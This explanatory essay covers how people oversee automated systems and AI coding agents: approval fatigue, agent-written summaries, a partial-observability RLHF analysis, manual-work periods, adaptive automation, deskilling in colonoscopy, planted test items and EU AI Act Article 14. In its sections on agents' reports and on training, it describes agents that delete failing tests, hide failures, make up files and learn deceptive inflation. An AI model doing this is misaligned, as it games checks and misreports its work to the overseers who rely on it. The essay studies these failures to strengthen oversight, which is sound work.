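- watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same
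- giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work

They also recommend breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. They acknowledge that measuring how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike designs that make them think harder. Some of the remedies could work against each other. For example, asking a probing question at every important step adds more prompts, which users may learn to answer as automatically as they click "approve."

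One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. There is some evidence of adaptation, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run without approving each step but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. This is good supervision if they interrupt at the right moments, but the report doesn't establish whether they do.

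Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help but would not solve the problem, because a tired user has to read them too, and a wrong explanation can increase trust in a wrong action.

Auto mode suggests a different approach, in which a model does most of the reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this. They recommend automatic checks for properties that need no human judgment, so that people can save their attention for decisions that do. The disagreement is over what happens to the attention this frees.

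The classifier judges whether an action is dangerous, not whether the work is correct, so it would let an agent write a payroll program that underpays everyone by 1 percent. People still have to find such errors, and the amount of work to check is growing. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers propose about 25 percent more code changes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half of their work week to read everything their agents produce. By August, agents working interactively with employees were putting in six hours for every hour the employees worked. At Anthropic, at least, sparing people permission prompts hasn't left them enough time to check the agents' work.

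### Agents that write their own reports

People who can't read all of an agent's work read its summary, so the agent decides what they learn about its mistakes. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass 200 tests but can't fix 12 of the failures, so it deletes those tests and reports that all tests pass. The report is literally true, and nothing in it would make a reader suspicious. Auto mode's default rules block an agent from deleting tests that guard security, but ordinary tests in the project folder don't have the same protection.

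Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents concealed failures from the people they worked for. Some agents reported unsupported results, substituted other sources for ones they couldn't reach, or made up files. The reasoning an agent displays may also differ from what drove its actions, so reading more of it is not a reliable check.

The obvious countermeasure is to compare the agent's summary with a record the agent did not write, such as its command log. Anthropic does something similar when an agent delegates part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. Before the main agent reads the subagent's final report, a classifier reviews the report and the subagent's actions, and adds a warning if it finds a problem. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest giving agents tasks that cannot succeed, such as summarizing a deleted file. An honest agent should report that the file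 is missing.

### Training on the approval of people who see only part

Concealment becomes a larger problem if developers train agents on people's reactions to the agents' work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behavior more common. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out what happens when the raters see only part of what the model did.

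Let τ stand for everything the agent did, G(τ) for its true value to the user, and o for the part that the user sees. The user can rate only what they believe happened:

estimated value = sum over every possible τ of P(τ given o) × G(τ)

P(τ given o) is the probability the user assigns to τ after seeing o. Training favors whatever raises this estimate, whether or not it raises the true value.

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to install a program. A working installation is worth 10 points and a failed one 0. The agent can hide the installation messages, or it can add a long report that wastes one point's worth of the user's time. A user who sees no messages thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the installation worked.

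| What the agent does | True value | User's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and shows nothing | 10 | 6 |
| Succeeds and writes a long report | 9 | 9 |
| Fails and shows the error | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and hides the error | 0 | 6 |

Training on these estimates teaches the agent to hide its failures, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, and to spend extra effort making its successes visible, which they call overjustification. They proved that, under their assumptions, the behavior that earns the best ratings must show at least one of these faults if it is not also the best behavior. The agent need not intend to deceive, because hiding errors is enough to earn better ratings.

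The proof assumes the user's beliefs are fixed, but a real user who had been fooled a few times would start to read silence as a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues also showed that developers who know exactly what the raters could see can sometimes work out the true values from the ratings, but that in other cases the ratings don't contain enough information.

The experiments on concealed failures have since shown that agents behave this way, although they don't prove that this kind of training is the cause. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to tired users. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, agents may learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve. Users would then check even less carefully, and their next approvals would be even less reliable. Anthropic's testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so training that treated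 every approval as correct would count 86 percent of those commands as good behavior. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't show that any developer has trained an agent this way.

They use the same reasoning to answer a third objection, that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. If alignment depends on feedback from people who prefer fluent and agreeable answers, training may reward the qualities that discourage checking. Using AI models to give the feedback instead, as developers increasingly do, would remove the human check without necessarily correcting its errors.

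Mitchell and colleagues would let developers train on approvals only if they audit them against an independent measure of how well people were checking. For example, a developer could plant in each session a command whose right answer is known in advance, and discard the approvals from any session where the user missed it. If users performed like Anthropic's testers, the developer would discard the approvals from 86 percent of sessions.

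## Keeping the operator alert and skilled enough to catch errors

Excluding inattentive users' approvals from an agent's training data doesn't make those users more attentive. Other researchers have tried to improve how well operators check the system, mostly by giving them back some of the work that had been automated.

### Ten minutes of manual work against complacency

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports an experiment in which people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator while software monitored the engine. Participants were supposed to catch the engine faults the software missed, but in the first 40 minutes they caught few. Some participants then monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes. After the software took over again, these participants caught significantly more of the faults it missed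 than people who had used it throughout.

In an earlier experiment with the same design, reported in the Navy collection edited by Morrison, 18 non-pilots worked for 90 minutes in three groups. The first group used the software throughout. In the second, everyone took over the engine gauges from minute 40 to minute 50. In the third, only people who had missed too many failures did so. All three groups caught about 35 percent of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. In the 40 minutes after the manual period, the second and third groups caught about 62 percent, although the gain shrank over that time.

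Pilots started from a higher level but showed the same pattern. Eight of them caught about 70 percent of engine faults when they did the monitoring themselves, but only about 55 percent of those the software missed. Ten minutes of manual monitoring improved pilots' detection too. In another experiment, non-pilots had a second manual period 20 minutes after the first, and their detection rate stayed above its starting level for the rest of the two-hour experiment.

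The manual period may work by making operators expect faults more often. While the software is on, it handles most faults, so operators rarely see one that needs a response. When they work without it, they have to respond to every fault, and people who often find a target are quicker to report the next one.

However, the number of failures people see may matter less than how predictable the automation is. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 people the same three tasks, with 16 engine faults every ten minutes. For half of the participants, the software's reliability was constant, and it missed either 2 or 7 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute period. For the others, it alternated between the two levels. After the first ten minutes, people whose software varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and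 after 40 minutes they caught more than 80 percent. When reliability was constant, it made no significant difference whether the software missed 2 faults or 7, though these subgroups were very small.

The researchers then switched the engine software off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a total failure. People used to constant reliability caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group. They had apparently kept some of their earlier working habits even when the software did nothing.

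Making good software fail on purpose would be a poor way to use this finding, because any added failure the operator missed could do damage. Manual periods avoid that problem, but their benefit may not last. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) gave half of 54 students five-minute manual periods after about 20 minutes of automation. These students caught more malfunctions during the manual periods, but no more than before once the automation returned. Five minutes may be too short, but this study had three times as many participants as the one in Morrison's collection. Designers should therefore not count on ten minutes of manual work to improve monitoring for the next 40.

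Manual periods may also weaken useful adjustments. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues recorded where people looked over 90 minutes. People looked at the automated task less and less when the automation never failed, and more and more when it always failed. Planned manual periods made both changes much smaller. The smaller decline would help an operator whose reliable automation is about to fail for the first time, but the smaller increase weakened a sensible response to automation that doesn't work.

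### Giving tasks back when vigilance falls

A fixed schedule returns the task whether or not the operator needs it. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, instead used EEG to decide when to return work to 14 professional Italian controllers. Each supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport in two 45-minute sessions. In one session, the software did almost everything, including resolving most conflicts. In the other, it checked the controller's vigilance every five minutes. If vigilance had been mostly low, it reduced the automation in several ways:

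- The controller had to accept incoming aircraft by hand and resolve conflicts that the software now only highlighted.
- The software highlighted any aircraft the controller had not looked at for the time it takes to fly 1.5 nautical miles, which is about 22 seconds at 250 knots.
- The controller's area of airspace grew.
- Questions about the traffic appeared on the screen.

When vigilance recovered, the software went back to full automation.

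| | Full automation throughout | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time rated as low vigilance | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Average vigilance score (0 is low, 1 is high) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Fall in the score from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Self-rated workload | 38 | 43 |

The differences in the first two rows were significant (p = 0.002 for both). The increase in workload was not.

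The main weakness is how the software learned to recognize low vigilance. Before the test, each controller watched highly automated traffic for 15 minutes and answered one question about it at minute 3 and another at minute 5. The software took the first five minutes as an example of high vigilance and the last five as an example of low vigilance. Nobody checked whether the controllers were less alert at the end. The software could also have told the two periods apart by anything else that changed over the 15 minutes, such as the contact between the electrodes and the skin. And because both questions came early, it may have learned to distinguish answering a question from only watching.

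In the adaptive session, controllers also had questions to answer and more to do. Manual work can change brain rhythms by itself, so the vigilance score might have risen even if the controllers were no better prepared for an unexpected error. Comparing only the fully automated parts of the two sessions would have helped to separate these effects, but Di Flumeri and colleagues did not report such a comparison. They also acknowledge that they had no control session in which the automation changed at random times, the kind of control that made Prinzel and colleagues' tracking experiment convincing.

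The eye-tracking results depend less on the EEG. Controllers looked at new aircraft slightly sooner in the adaptive session (p = 0.045). They usually did so within about five seconds, long before the software would have highlighted a neglected aircraft, so the highlights probably don't explain the difference. But people probably scan a screen more when they have more to do on it, however vigilant they are.

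The experiment doesn't show whether controllers caught more errors. Di Flumeri and colleagues thought they couldn't measure performance, because full automation requires no actions from the controller. But they could have let the software miss the same few conflicts in both sessions and counted how many the controllers caught. It would be better for an independent group to run that test, because four of the researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company in this field, and had patented a method for estimating mental states.

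### Loss of skill

An alert operator may still lack the skill to recognize an error or take over. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced AI that detects possible growths during the examination, and doctors then had the AI on some days but not others.

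Budzyń and others compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Zhou (2025) critically reviews the study and gives its results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

| Examinations without AI | Before the AI arrived | After the AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
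| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Only the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent was statistically significant (p = 0.009), with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, but these were too rare to compare reliably.

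The study was observational and had no comparison centers that went without AI during the same months, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Zhou adds that the paper did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do much of the looking, or make clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI. The patients also differed between the two groups, though some of the differences would not explain the fall. For example, the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. After statistical adjustment for such differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

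Three months is also a short time for doctors this experienced to lose a skill. The 19 doctors averaged 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may instead have picked up a habit of searching less. Zhou cites a study in which people's eyes traveled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when AI marked the growths. Doctors who had come to rely on the marks to guide their search might look less thoroughly without them.

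The Decoder reports that experts responded to the study by calling for training, performance monitoring and regular practice without AI. But these doctors were already getting such practice, since the 648 later examinations amount to about 34 per doctor in three months, or two to three a week. If the AI did cause the decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Doctors may also need to know how many growths they are missing.

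A decline in unaided performance could be worth accepting. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. Suppose detection rises by 8 percentage points when AI is on and falls by 6 when it is off. A clinic then finds adenomas in more patients overall if it uses AI in more than 6 / (6 + 8), or 43 percent, of examinations. But Zhou's own hospital found no significant benefit from AI in a three-month trial. There, even a small loss of unaided skill would have left patients worse off.

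The Polish study did not test whether doctors using the AI caught growths that it missed. Catching those growths takes much the same skill as searching without the AI, so doctors who got worse at searching unaided would probably also catch fewer of the growths the AI missed.

Airlines have long faced the problem of keeping operators skilled. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert after finding an increase in manual flying errors in flight data. The agency encouraged airlines to include manual flying in their training and to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when workload is low. European regulators gave similar advice the same year. The US agency did not specify in the alert how many hours of practice a pilot needs. Practice on ordinary flights mostly maintains the skills those flights require, so airlines can also have pilots practice rare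 emergencies in a simulator.

### Planted test items

Practice does little for errors that people hardly ever see. One solution is to add artificial errors, as airports do when they screen bags. The method is called threat image projection, and it works as follows:

1. Staff build a library of X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs.
2. Now and then, software inserts one of these pictures into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.
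3. The screener, who doesn't know which bags contain a test item, decides whether to stop the bag.
4. The screen then reveals the test item, and the software records a hit or a miss.

To make the test item look real, the software has to darken the picture as a real object would. If part of the bag lets through 50 percent of the X-rays and a knife would let through 20 percent, the combined picture should show 10 percent (0.5 × 0.2) getting through where they overlap. A screener who finds the test item must look at the bag again without it, because the bag could also contain a real weapon.

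Test items make threats less rare from the screener's point of view, which should reduce the misses that come with rarity. Feedback should also help, because screeners can learn from a test item that they have just missed something. Without test items, they get almost constant confirmation that bags are harmless.

Screeners' scores on test items take a long time to become informative. If a screener finds 40 of 50 test items, the score is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 percent. With one test item in every 100 bags, a screener has to check 5,000 bags to see 50 test items. Managers also have to count false alarms, because a screener who stopped every bag would find every test item.

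People may also learn to recognize the tests. A screener who has seen the same picture of a knife several times may remember it, and a badly inserted item may have odd edges or extend beyond the side of the bag. Suppose a screener recognizes a share k of the test items as tests and always reports them, but finds only a share d of the rest. Then

score = k + (1 − k) × d

If k is 0.5 and d is 0.6, the score is 80 percent, but the screener would find only 60 percent of real threats. Managers can check for inflated scores by regularly adding new pictures and comparing the scores for new and old ones. They also need a varied library. If it contains many knives but no unusual explosives, screeners will still hardly ever see the latter, and people are especially likely to miss the rarest kinds of item.

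Mitchell and colleagues propose similar tests for people who oversee AI agents. Anyone who missed a test would take a break, switch to a different task or be retrained. A single miss is weak evidence, because even a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors misses one in five. Acting after two misses in a row would be fairer, since that reviewer would miss both tests in any given pair only 4 percent of the time, while someone who caught 13.6 percent, like Anthropic's testers, would miss both 75 percent of the time.

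Test commands planted among an agent's requests must do no harm if the user approves them, so the software has to block them before they run. They should also resemble the agent's real mistakes. A user who learns that the tests always involve erasing a whole disk might catch every test and still let the agent delete the wrong branch.

### Extra work at the wrong moment

All of these measures give the operator more to do, and whether they help can depend on timing. *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999), includes an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn with 24 pilots. In a one-hour simulated flight, steering was hard for the first and last 20 minutes and easy for the middle 20. Software monitored the engine but sometimes missed faults.

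| Group of eight pilots | Hard phases | Easy phase |
|---|---|---|
| Well-timed help | Software took over part of the steering | Pilots monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes |
| Badly timed help | Pilots had to take back engine monitoring | Software took over part of the steering |
| No changes | Same tasks as in the easy phase | Same tasks as in the hard phases |

Pilots who got well-timed help caught significantly more of the engine software's failures than the other groups (p < 0.001) and reported a lower workload. Those who got badly timed help did no better than pilots whose automation never changed, and did worse on some measures.

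The well-timed group stayed ahead in the last phase, after the engine software took over again. The researchers attribute this to the manual period, but these pilots also had help with steering at that point, which left them more attention for the engine. A fourth group that had the manual period but no steering help would have separated the two effects.

This result is a problem for systems that return work when vigilance is low. Extra work could help a controller who is drowsy because little is happening. But a controller can also be exhausted after hours of heavy traffic, and giving that person more aircraft to manage would be like the badly timed help in the pilot experiment. A system that measures only vigilance can't distinguish the two cases, so it should also measure traffic levels, and call in a colleague if the controller is too tired to take the work.

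Frequent switching may itself do harm. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, steering switched to automation between 3 and 10 times in each 20-minute session, and performance was worse with more switches. Early results also suggested that switching did less harm when people controlled it themselves.

Whether periods of manual work are worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails and how serious the failures are. Suppose a company requires ten minutes of manual work for every 40 minutes of automation, and this raises the share of failures the operator catches from 35 to 62 percent, as in the first manual-period experiment. If the automation fails once in 1,000 hours, the operator catches one extra failure for about every 3,700 hours of automation, which requires more than 900 hours of manual work. That could easily be worthwhile if a failure might crash an aircraft, but not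 if it would misfile an invoice. The true benefit is also uncertain, because the automation in these experiments failed every few minutes.

Planted test items take much less of the operator's time. If one item in 100 is a test, the operator reviews about 1 percent more items. However, the tests create a record of each worker's mistakes, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a measure may become unreliable once it is a target. A reviewer who will lose a bonus for missing tests has a reason to flag anything that looks like one, which raises both the reviewer's score and the number of false alarms.

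### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the article, those people must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard the system. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

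These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Coding agents are usually not high-risk systems, and aviation is mostly subject to its own safety rules, so Article 14 will not directly cover many of the systems researchers have studied most.

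The article does not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure the actual rate. It requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a warning in the manual, which would probably do little to help a reviewer who is tired or used to approving everything.

The measures tested so far could help with different parts of the article.

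| What overseers must be able to do | Measure that could help | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Notice anomalies | Manual periods when workload is low | The benefit may end when the automation returns |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Planted errors, with feedback on misses | People may learn to recognize the tests |
| Interpret the system's output | Regular work without AI | Nobody knows how much is enough |
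| Override or stop the system | Practice in taking over, including in rare emergencies | Practice may not resemble a real failure |

Planted errors are the best place to start, because they also show how well the other measures work. A hospital or employer that knows its reviewers catch 30 percent of planted errors has a reason to change something. If it only kept a log of approvals, it might believe its oversight was effective.

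For AI that identifies people remotely, for instance from camera footage, Article 14 requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. If each catches 60 percent of the system's errors and they miss errors independently, together they catch 84 percent. But *Redundant Automation Monitoring* found that people who share a monitoring task may make less effort, which can cancel out the benefit of a second person. If each person's catch rate fell to 37 percent, the two together would catch about 60 percent, the same as one person working alone. In the experiment, when people sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and teams did better than individuals. Planted errors could provide that feedback if each reviewer answers without seeing the other's decision.
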